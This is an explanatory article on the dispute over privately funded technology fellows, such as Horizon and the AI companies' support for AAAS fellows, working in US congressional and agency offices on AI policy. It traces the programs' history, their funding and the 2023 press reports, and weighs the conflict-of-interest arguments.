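# The Controversy over Privately Funded Technology Fellows in US Congressional and Agency Offices

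## How privately paid fellows came to work in US government offices

A placement fellow works full time in a government office or think tank for a fixed term, usually a year or two, while an outside body pays the salary. The host office assigns and supervises the work. The outside body recruits the fellow and often runs a short course on how Washington works. Scientists have worked in the US Congress on these terms since 1973. The arrangement became controversial when the news outlet Politico reported in October and December 2023 on two groups of fellows who worked on artificial intelligence. The Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon), a nonprofit that began with money from one large grantmaker, paid one group. AI companies had helped pay for the other, which worked in Senate offices. Critics saw a conflict of interest and a tilt in AI policy toward the long-term risks that worried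 the grantmaker. The programs answered that government is short of technical staff and that only the host offices direct the fellows.

A fellow who spent 2020 in the office of the Speaker of the House had a fairly typical placement. She applied in 2019 to TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in congressional offices, hoping to work on consumer protection. Landing with the Speaker was "totally unexpected," she told Roll Call in *Trading startups for statutes*. According to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, applicants write a policy memo and go through several rounds of interviews, and staff check their references. New fellows then have an orientation in January and meet the offices that might take them. In the Speaker's office, the fellow worked on a bill to extend broadband to underserved areas and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets.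 She had expected the loudest people on social media to hold the power, but found that leadership posts, committee seats and seniority mattered more than good ideas. When the year ended, she moved to the Commerce Department to work on AI policy.

Fellows' work varies considerably. Two fellows with different sponsors worked for Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico a few years apart. A materials scientist funded by the engineering society IEEE-USA updated the text of a bill on the national laboratories, worked with its Republican cosponsor and saw it pass as part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. This fellow also helped the senator secure $2 billion for laboratory infrastructure, then took a job handling federal relations for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The other, a roboticist funded by TechCongress, described in *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* how she spent two to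 five days preparing a briefing memo and five-minute lines of questioning for each committee hearing. She also contributed to two bills, one on testing AI. Fellows can therefore influence legislation, and questions about the interests they bring with them or later serve predate the dispute over AI.

### The older programs

The American Political Science Association (APSA) began placing fellows on congressional staffs in 1953. Outsiders knew little about how Congress worked, and the association wanted political scientists and journalists to learn it from the inside and tell the public, according to APSA's *History of the Congressional Fellowship Program*. Later programs had nearly the opposite purpose, bringing outside expertise to Congress. They began in 1973, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the country's largest general scientific society, sent seven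 fellows to congressional offices to advise on technical legislation. The American Physical Society paid two of the seven, according to the society. Other scientific societies also sent fellows.

Early fellows followed a routine much like today's. The first fellow from the American Geophysical Union had two weeks of instruction in legislative process and politics, then interviewed with dozens of congressional staff to find a host, according to Vicki Zwart in the union's history of its program. He split his term between the White House science office and a House committee. AAAS has since extended its program to federal agencies and the courts. According to AAAS's *Program History*, the 2024–25 class has 281 fellows and the program has more than 30 partner societies. One 1982 fellow later served in Congress and hosted several fellows himself.

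For about two decades Congress also had technical advisers on its own payroll. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give members early notice of the good and bad effects of new technology, and the office produced roughly 750 assessments, background papers and other studies. A 1995 New York Times report, *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, put its budget at $22 million a year and its staff at fewer than 200. Congress ended the funding that year, during a broader drive to shrink government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, critics mainly complained that the office duplicated work other bodies did or could do, and some also called its reports slow, costly or biased. Congress never repealed the statute, so it could reopen the office with an appropriation alone. The House voted $6 million for that purpose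 in 2019, but the final act left it out.

The dates only partly support the view that the fellowships were a stopgap for the closed Office of Technology Assessment. AAAS fellows arrived a year after Congress created the office and worked alongside it until it closed. The two also provided different kinds of help. The office answered to a board with members from both parties and both chambers, while a fellow works for one member or one committee and is paid by an outside organization.

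TechCongress was founded after the closure and better fits the account of fellowships as a stopgap. Its founder, Travis Moore, had worked for Representative Henry Waxman for six years. Roll Call's *Bridging Technology and Policy, One Fellow at a Time* (2015) reports that when National Security Agency surveillance became a major issue on Capitol Hill, Moore realized that he did not understand the technology and that nobody else in Congress seemed to either. He copied the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's program for medical professionals. People in Washington liked the idea, but Moore recalled that people in Silicon Valley doubted engineers would give up their salaries to wear a coat and tie and work five days a week in a congressional office.

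Moore launched the program in October 2015 inside New America, a Washington think tank. It offered fellows $52,500 for nine months' work (a rate of $70,000 a year) plus relocation costs, and let them choose their placements. More than 200 technologists applied in three weeks, and the first two fellows started in January 2016. New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016) acknowledged the "philanthropic seed investment" of the program's first donor, the entrepreneur and investor Reid Hoffman. A technology investor was therefore paying for technology staff in Congress six years before Horizon's first fellows started work.

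Five foundations had jointly backed TechCongress before the Knight Foundation gave it $1 million, according to Knight Foundation's *TechCongress to promote better technology policy making and leadership in Congress*. In 2019 the Hewlett Foundation added $250,000 over two years. In Hewlett Foundation's *New America*, the ultimate objective was for Capitol Hill to hire technical staff on its own. In 2017 two former fellows had already become the first technologists the Senate hired. TechCongress left New America in 2021. By early 2026 it had placed about 140 people, and Moore said two-thirds had moved into public service or nonprofit work.

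### Open Philanthropy's trial

Horizon grew out of a trial that Open Philanthropy ran in 2022. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. For many of its grants, it makes the recommendation and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, supplies the money. Its causes include global health, farm animal welfare, pandemics and advanced AI. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT.

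Moskovitz has publicly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Many of its members give to global health. Part of the movement prioritizes preventing human extinction, including extinction from AI, and often justifies this with longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

Longtermism was an explicit motive for the fellowship. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* appeared in 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It said the aim was to enlarge the community of people working where US policy meets Open Philanthropy's longtermist work, especially on AI and biosecurity. The organizers would look for some technology expertise, signs that a person suited policy work, and "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist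 interests and priorities." They advised that someone from health technology could usually count as having relevant experience, because people in Washington use the phrase more loosely than people in San Francisco do. They gave personality and communication more weight than knowledge, which they thought was easier to teach.

The organizers, posting on the forum as Technology Policy Fellowship, otherwise expected a fellow's experience to closely resemble TechCongress or AAAS, with similar target offices in government. They named two differences. Their program would also place people in think tanks, and they were particularly keen on applicants who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term implications of a small set of technologies. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon, a later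 and separate organization, denies screening applicants for ideological alignment. The same denial would be hard to make for the trial, given the preference its organizers stated.

Open Philanthropy had reason to think that offices would take the fellows. In its call for applications, Open Philanthropy noted that TechCongress fellows had received seven placement offers each in 2020, and that 100 congressional offices had wanted one of AAAS's 30 fellows in 2019. The money took different routes depending on the host. Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly through scholarship grants and paid others through a think tank or partner organization. (The law on outside pay also differs between Congress and the agencies, where the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets staff of some nonprofits serve on assignment.)

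In January 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for a trial group of 15 fellows. That is about $191,000 per fellow, though the sum also covered grants to some host organizations and the cost of running the program. Ten of the 15 were initially placed at think tanks, including the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The other five went to a senator's office, a Senate Commerce subcommittee, the Pentagon's policy office, the federal cybersecurity agency and the Department of Health and Human Services. The fellow at the health department helped run the program that sent out free COVID tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff.

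It is a little unclear how closely Open Philanthropy managed the trial. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run it independently. An Open Philanthropy spokesman told Politico that Horizon's founders were consultants to the grantmaker until they had their own legal entity, and that the grantmaker took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Yet the call for applications went out in Open Philanthropy's name, and fellows needed approval from both Open Philanthropy and their host to renew a placement. The most likely explanation seems to be that the consultants wrote and applied those terms on Open Philanthropy's behalf, which would be consistent with both accounts.

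### How Horizon places a fellow

Zwetsloot, who had also spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, came to the project from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where he had studied the AI workforce and helped with hiring. He kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy for *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that hiring them was risky and that it was often easier to teach policy people the basics of AI. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives his account of the shortage some support, putting the share of AI PhD graduates who enter government at under 1%, but Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors and so is not a neutral source.

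He and his colleagues set up Horizon as a separate nonprofit in 2022. Its first tax filing, which Siviq republishes, listed two employees and three voting board members, one of them independent. Its second group had 20 fellows. Horizon kept the trial's method almost unchanged, and its call for 2027, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), still describes training fellows, matching them and then placing them.

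Fellows train before their placements. The 2023 group trained part time for ten weeks, at seven to ten hours a week, so that participants could keep their jobs or finish their degrees. The program included one remote weekend and one in Washington. Participants learned who makes policy and how, practiced writing for policymakers, and heard from people who had worked in policy. Those bound for Congress instead took three weeks of paid, full-time training in Washington with a partner organization. These details come from Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the call for applications for that group, which still went out under the grantmaker's name.

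A candidate and a host office must both agree to a match. The program helps candidates draw up a shortlist, introduces them to hiring managers, comments on their writing samples and coaches them for interviews. Candidates for agencies and think tanks had two months to win an offer, and those for Congress had three weeks. Anyone without an offer at the end left the program, but in the trial year all 15 finalists found a place. Because hosts could turn down anyone they did not want, the program could not place a particular person in a particular office. It did, however, select the pool from which hosts chose.

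Most fellows then began a paid placement with a first term of 12 months and a possible second term. Junior fellows, mostly recent graduates who worked at think tanks, started with six months and could stay for a year. A fellow could spend one year at a think tank and the next in government, or the other way round. One graduate of a Georgetown University biosecurity program planned to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then move to the executive branch. According to Zwetsloot, the fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on. Horizon's staff check in occasionally and help with the search for a permanent job.

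In 2023 Horizon fellows received a base salary of $105,000 a year, or $70,000 for junior fellows. They also received $15,000 a year toward health care, up to $3,000 a year for professional development, and $3,000 if they had to move to Washington. An AI engineer could earn far more in industry. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon had set the salary with government pay in mind, because a higher one might attract people who would never stay on at a public salary. Horizon, like TechCongress, wanted its fellows to move into permanent public service.

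### Where Horizon's money came from

Zwetsloot planned for Open Philanthropy to become one funder among several, but at the start it was nearly the only one. In 2023 Good Ventures reported a grant to Horizon of $11,837,990 for general support, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings. Horizon's 2022 revenue was $11,937,990, exactly $100,000 more, which matches the 2022 grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a related body. Horizon therefore almost certainly booked the Good Ventures grant in 2022, when it was promised, and Good Ventures listed it a year later. The $11.8 million that press accounts date to 2023 looks like the new nonprofit's launch money, and it made up practically all of Horizon's first-year income.

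| Year | Horizon's revenue | Horizon's spending | Largest grants that donors reported for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $6.5 million |
| 2023 | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | Good Ventures, $11.8 million |
| 2024 | $13.1 million | $5.2 million | National Philanthropic Trust, $7.5 million; Vanguard Charitable, $3.4 million |

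The revenue and spending figures are also from Grantable. The Chronicle reported that Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, presumably counting a different twelve months. Adding up the donors' column would not give a reliable total. The Silicon Valley and Good Ventures grants come to $18.3 million, but Horizon's combined revenue for 2022 and 2023 was $16.3 million, so some of the grant money must be counted twice or fall outside those years.

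The later money is harder to trace. The National Philanthropic Trust, Vanguard Charitable and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation all manage donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor put in money and then suggest grants from it. The tax filing names the institution that holds the account but not the donor. In 2024 the two largest recorded gifts to Horizon, totaling nearly $11 million, came through such funds, and the public filings do not show whether the donors were new supporters or people close to the old one. Zwetsloot's hope of a wider base may well have come true by then, but it cannot be confirmed from these records.

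Known donors include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, which the Chronicle listed as supporters in 2023. The filings also list the David and Lucile Packard Foundation ($75,000 in 2024), the Guardian of Angels Foundation ($250,000 over two years) and the US arm of Giving What We Can ($104,741), an effective altruist group whose members pledge part of their income to charity. These amounts are all much smaller than the Good Ventures grant.

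Horizon has also made grants, some of them to the programs it had copied. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another compilation of filings, lists $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington science-policy group, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. Horizon's grants to all recipients total about $1.2 million, of which roughly $1.1 million went out in 2023, based on the year-on-year change that Grantable reports. Horizon's income up to then had come largely from Good Ventures, so some of Moskovitz and Tuna's money likely reached TechCongress and AAAS through Horizon, though the filings do not trace individual dollars.

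## What the 2023 press reports found

Horizon's second group of fellows had been working for only a few months when a Politico article made the program controversial. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on October 13, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's website already listed the fellows and their hosts, but few people had noticed how many of the offices working on AI legislation had a fellow, or who funded them.

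### Horizon's fellows in Congress and the agencies

In the autumn of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was working toward AI legislation with three main allies: Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Photographs from a closed Senate forum that September, where senators met technology executives and researchers, showed the fellows from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices in the room.

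Another fellow worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had recently proposed requiring companies to get a government license to build or release advanced AI. The fellow had come directly from OpenAI, and the senator's spokesperson would not tell Politico whether the fellow was helping with the plan. Bordelon also found current or former Horizon fellows at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Others worked at think tanks, including the RAND Corporation, a large organization that does much of its work for the government, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

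Going by the host offices' replies, four of the six congressional placements in the report were AI fellows still on outside pay. Young's fellow specialized in biosecurity, had little to do with AI policy and mostly helped with Young's work on a national biotechnology commission, according to the senator's spokesperson. The Senate Commerce fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act and had since joined the committee's staff, so Horizon was presumably no longer paying that salary.

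Politico could not determine how much the program cost. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, would not say how much the grantmaker had spent on the fellows since the first grant of nearly $3 million, and called the number "in flux." Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy. Most of this information later became available in tax filings.

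### Grants to think tanks and a licensing proposal

Horizon received a small part of the money described in the October report. CSET, where Zwetsloot had worked, received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before it launched in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, together more than thirty times the cost of the fellowship trial. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of the center's funding. The Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, received several smaller grants, including one in 2020 for the work of a researcher who later argued for licensing advanced AI.

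One of CSET's program directors also went to the Biden White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, according to records the Washington Examiner obtained for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying the director's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month. A Horizon placement usually costs the host nothing, so the two arrangements raise somewhat different questions, even though Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and Horizon.

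Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on potential risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Matheny was CSET's founding director, then worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and in September 2023 joined the five-member trust that helps oversee the AI company Anthropic. The October report did not include a third grant. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*, Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million that month, also at Matheny's discretion, and part of it went to a technology policy training program. The three grants total $26 million.

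Bordelon also reported ties between people connected to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, the year before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Asana and OpenAI shared a board member. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaking and recommended the October gift to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board, and a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz told Politico that any return on his Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy, and Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic.

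The report's most specific example of attempted influence came from Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and did not involve a Horizon fellow. On April 19, 2023, Alstott emailed several people at the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic group of eBay's founder, a detailed licensing proposal meant to slow the spread of advanced AI systems. He wrote that about "40 Hill staffers of both parties" had already received it. He added that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND confirmed the contents of the email and said he had wanted privacy because the draft was unfinished.

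Bordelon noted that Alstott sent the email in the same month as RAND's first AI grant. The timing suggests a link, but the report gave no evidence that the grant paid for the proposal, and RAND denied that any funder shaped its recommendations. Bordelon did not report that Horizon fellows were among the 40 staffers or that Blumenthal and Hawley had drawn on the draft. Alstott also testified publicly to a Senate subcommittee in September about existential risks from AI, and Senator Mitt Romney said afterward that testimony from Alstott and others had underscored his fear of the technology.

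### The AAAS AI cohort

Seven weeks after the first report, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in the Senate. They worked for Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden of Oregon, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and Mark Kelly of Arizona, and for the Senate Banking Committee. Five had PhDs, and two had held jobs at large technology companies. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia together directly provided about 35 percent of the program's funding. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest.

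The idea for a special cohort of AI fellows came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and was also a strategic adviser to OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, Mundie asked Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS, whether the incoming class of fellows had any focus on AI. It did not, and the next class would not start until September 2024. Mundie warned that Congress would have no AI specialists from the program to advise it until then. Parikh agreed to the special cohort within a few weeks. Mundie then wrote to friends who ran AI companies, some of which gave money, and contributed a small sum himself. Mundie told Politico that he had acted on his own initiative, and OpenAI's spokesperson agreed.

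Politico dated the placements to October, but Akin's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), an entry in the law firm's policy tracker, reports that the six were already working for their senators by September 5, at most about two months after the dinner. The funding was unusual for AAAS, whose main fellowship program gets the vast majority of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. Google and OpenAI had never donated to AAAS before. AAAS said the companies had no say over who became a fellow or where the fellows went.

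Horizon gave the AAAS cohort $150,000, which Zwetsloot described as "leftover general funds," and the figure matches the grant to AAAS in Horizon's tax filings. Politico's two groups therefore shared a funding source, but they were separate programs. Five companies with products to sell paid for a third of the AAAS cohort, while a foundation had launched Horizon's fellowship.

The same December report covered two technology fellows from the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation. Google was the named presenter of the fellow in Representative Barbara Lee's office, and Facebook was the named presenter of the one in Representative Bennie Thompson's. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, said they had no influence over the choice of fellows or offices. Anyone who looked up these fellows could see the company's name, whereas the corporate money for the AAAS cohort went into a common pool.

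TechCongress also had fellows working on AI at the Senate Commerce and House Science Committees, according to its *Where They're Serving* and *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023). The table combines these placements with those in Politico's two reports.

| Host office | Horizon | AAAS AI cohort | Other sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Heinrich (D) | AI fellow | One fellow | |
| Sen. Rounds (R) | AI fellow | One fellow | |
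| Sen. Young (R) | Biosecurity fellow | | |
| Sen. Blumenthal (D) | AI fellow, previously at OpenAI | | |
| Sens. Cassidy (R), Kelly (D) and Wyden (D) | | One fellow each | |
| Sen. Thune (R) | | | TechCongress |
| Senate Banking Committee | | One fellow | |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Former fellow, by then on staff | | TechCongress |
| House Science Committee | AI fellow | | TechCongress |
| Reps. Lee (D) and Thompson (D) | | | Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, with Google and Facebook |
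| Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments | Current or former fellows | | |
| RAND and CSET | Fellows | | |

Heinrich and Rounds each had two AI fellows paid with outside money, so fellows were concentrated around Schumer's group. This does not show that funders picked those offices. Senators who were writing AI bills had the most use for an AI specialist, and Horizon could not place a fellow with them unless they agreed. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mundie, by contrast, explicitly proposed putting experts in the offices at the forefront of AI policy. The table also shows that Horizon was not the only program placing fellows. TechCongress expected to place 24 technologists in Congress during 2023, although not all of them worked on AI.

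### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

Politico had published a similar story 18 months earlier, in March 2022. In it, Alex Thompson described the close relationship between the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, Schmidt Futures had paid the salaries of at least two of the office's employees through a government fellowship program. The House Republican Conference's *Biden's Science Office Indirectly Funded by Big Tech Foundation* (2022) quotes Politico's finding that more than a dozen officials in the 140-person office were associates of Schmidt, including some of his current or former employees.

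In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) wrote about the affair for EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. One official who had received the payments later became the office's chief of staff. The office's lawyers had urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Two others kept part-time jobs at a biotechnology institute whose board Schmidt chaired. Winters also listed Schmidt's holdings in companies that stood to gain from federal AI spending, including a military AI contractor.

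Politico reported in a second article, in December 2022, that Schmidt was helping to fund dozens of administration jobs. Much of that money went through the Federation of American Scientists, and the Republican senator Charles Grassley later asked the White House office for its communications with the federation and for details of the staff the federation paid. In both the Schmidt and Horizon cases, a very rich technology figure paid for staff through a nonprofit, which is why one critic in the October 2023 report called Open Philanthropy's network the same playbook. But Schmidt's associates made up nearly a tenth of a single White House office, a far larger share than Horizon's fellows made up anywhere in Congress.

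### RAND and Biden's AI order

Politico's next report, in mid-December 2023, covered President Biden's October 30 executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, restated its main findings in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny had told an internal RAND meeting the week before the signing that the organization's analyses had informed "a key executive action."

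Cruz also wrote that all six recommendations in a senior RAND official's September 2023 testimony appear in the order. That fits the account of RAND's involvement, but similar ideas were circulating widely in Washington that summer, and the match alone does not show who wrote the order.

Bordelon explained why this report mattered in an interview with his Politico colleague Schreckinger (2023), *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. He had obtained a recording of a meeting at which some RAND employees objected to the organization's direction on AI. He did not think it especially unusual for officials to move between the White House and a think tank. He was more troubled by RAND's links to effective altruism and the size of Open Philanthropy's grants. He understood that those grants often came with few conditions beyond a subject to work on. He thought setting the subject was enough to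 influence think tanks, because many that took the money ended up stressing the same risk. Neither Cruz's letter nor the interview connects a Horizon fellow to the drafting of the order, so they provide evidence about the wider network but little about placement fellows.

### How far the evidence went

The basic facts in these reports have held up. Horizon and Open Philanthropy did not dispute the placements. AAAS supplied the 35 percent figure, RAND confirmed the licensing email, and the Washington Examiner later reported the same $97 million total for CSET.

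The reports had weaker evidence about what the fellows did. Bordelon wrote that Horizon fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. His evidence was the photographs from the Senate forum and an Open Philanthropy web page that said fellows would help draft legislation and educate members. He did not cite a bill that a fellow had written or a witness to a fellow pressing a senator to worry about extinction. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document on choosing fellows gave him better grounds for questioning how the program selected people, which is a separate matter from how they behaved in their jobs.

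Bordelon also wrote that Open Philanthropy was acting "through" Horizon. This was a fair description of the funding, since one funder had supplied nearly all of Horizon's first-year income, but its implication about who managed the fellows was an inference that both organizations rejected. The suggestion that licensing would benefit leading AI companies was a forecast by outside experts, and Levine argued the reverse. Bordelon himself reported that a co-founder of Anthropic, one of those companies, had opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners."

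The October headline's claim that the network "took over Washington" was an exaggeration. The report named six congressional offices, in a Congress with 535 voting members, plus three departments and a few think tanks. "Well placed in a young policy field" would have been more accurate. Politico's language then grew stronger. Its year-end feature, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, said effective altruists were "dominating" how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI, and quoted an unnamed biosecurity researcher who called their arrival an "epic infiltration." Yet the same feature described Representative Ted Lieu, an influential Democrat on AI, as noncommittal when an advocate urged him to restrict open-source models. Schumer said that experts disagreed about catastrophic risk and that he would look at it seriously. Lawmakers and staff on the House Science Committee, which had hosted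 a Horizon fellow that autumn, were also uneasy about a federal standards agency's plan to work with RAND on AI safety, partly because of RAND's link to Open Philanthropy, according to two unnamed sources in Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

No one Politico quoted accused the fellows, their hosts or their funders of breaking a law. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not be allowed to work on issues in which their funders had a policy interest. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology think tank, said the use of company-branded fellows was probably not illegal but almost certainly unethical. Bordelon's October report mistakenly cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act as permission for nonprofits to pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in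 agencies. Congressional fellowships rest on other rules.

### How others received the reports

Other outlets repeated the October findings within days and tended to state them more strongly. On the day Politico published its report, the hosts of the left-wing online show The Young Turks told viewers it was "very obvious" that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to hide its ties to the fellows (TYT, 2023). Politico had reported this as the suspicion of a former congressman, David Skaggs. One host also warned of a "wholesale takeover of our government." Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. That word is hard to reconcile with a public list of fellows and host offices, although few people outside Washington would have known to look for it. For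 scale, Lazzaro also noted that five of the largest technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation described Open Philanthropy as left-wing. The story therefore appealed both to people who saw Silicon Valley escaping regulation and to people who saw a liberal donor trying to impose it. In a 2024 letter, Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. This was wrong, since its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, who had ties to those companies but did not run them.

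Horizon's fullest chance to respond in 2023 came at the end of November, when The Chronicle of Philanthropy interviewed Zwetsloot. The Chronicle asked about Open Philanthropy's focus on long-term risk and the fellows who had come from large AI companies. Zwetsloot said that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes, and that some former employees of AI companies were among those companies' sharper critics.

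The October report drew a short, divided discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the call for the first fellows had appeared two years earlier. One commenter accused Politico of bad faith and of holding criticism of the movement to a lower standard than defenses of it. Another complained that Bordelon had flatly contradicted Levine's argument about the cost of licensing without giving reasons. A third thought it entirely reasonable to raise the investments, the board seat and the marriage, but guessed there was about a 70 percent chance that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with the ordinary dealings of companies and foundations with Congress. Another took Open Philanthropy's influence on Congress as fact and blamed the movement for the coverage, saying it had written its arguments about AI for people who already agreed with them.

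## Whether outside pay is a conflict of interest

No one Politico quoted accused the fellows of breaking a law, so the critics' complaint was mainly about ethics. A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could influence how someone carries out a public duty, whether or not it does. The critics therefore had to show that the funder had an interest in the fellow's work and that the pay gave the fellow a reason to care about that interest, but not that the fellow had acted on the funder's behalf.

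### The critics' case

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) proposed the strictest rule. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he argued that congressional fellows should stay off any issue in which their funder has a specific policy interest, and should not draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might conceivably gain. His argument about Horizon is roughly that fellows do the work of congressional staff, Open Philanthropy has an interest in AI policy, and people have some reason to please whoever pays them, so the fellows it pays should not work on AI.

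Fellows clearly do staff work. A spokesperson for the House Science Committee told Politico that its Horizon fellow helped advance the committee's AI priorities under the direction of policy staff. Stretton's argument that pay matters did not depend on any fellow misbehaving, because the Senate expects its staff to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. He was less precise about the funder's interest when he said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress." Open Philanthropy was a grantmaker with ties to two AI companies, and Politico identified only one Horizon fellow who had come straight from such a company.

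Two months later Stretton told Bordelon that most people would be concerned if Bank of America or Chase funded staff on the Banking Committee. The comparison fits the AAAS AI cohort, which AI companies partly funded, better than it fits Horizon.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more troubled by concealment. Paying fellows through Horizon looked to him like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or leading AI companies, and he called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." He compared this to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, using a nominally independent foundation to fund foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Unlike the funder in Stretton's comparison, which has a business interest,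 AIPAC would be advancing a cause and would not profit from the arrangement.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both correctly replied that TechCongress and AAAS also pay fellows, but this does not answer Stretton's objection. POGO had criticized congressional fellowships since 2016, and its early examples included fellows from nuclear weapons laboratories and an engineering society. It did not oppose fellowships altogether, since it ran a small program of its own in 2018 and 2019.

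### Money, a cause and the next job

People in this dispute used the word "conflict" for at least three interests. A funder may make money from a policy or believe in it, or a fellow may hope for a job with someone who cares about the policy. The evidence for each is quite different.

Open Philanthropy did have financial links to AI companies, but they were less direct than they may appear. Its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, bought no shares. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the grant was "to support work on AI safety, not an equity investment." The year before, Sam Altman had invested in Moskovitz's company Asana. That might have given Moskovitz some goodwill toward Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but it gave him no share of OpenAI's profits.

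Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is the strongest item on the list, because he stood to gain if the company did. It was small next to his fortune, since all the investors in that 2021 round together put in $124 million, less than 1% of the nearly $19 billion that Politico gave as his net worth in 2023. Moskovitz pledged any returns to philanthropy and said that he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to address safety and security as transformative AI came to market. If he keeps the pledge, the investment will not make him personally richer, though his philanthropy will have more to spend, possibly including on AI policy. His answer responds well to the charge of greed, but it tends to support the charge that he was pursuing a cause, because it gives the investment and the grants the same purpose.

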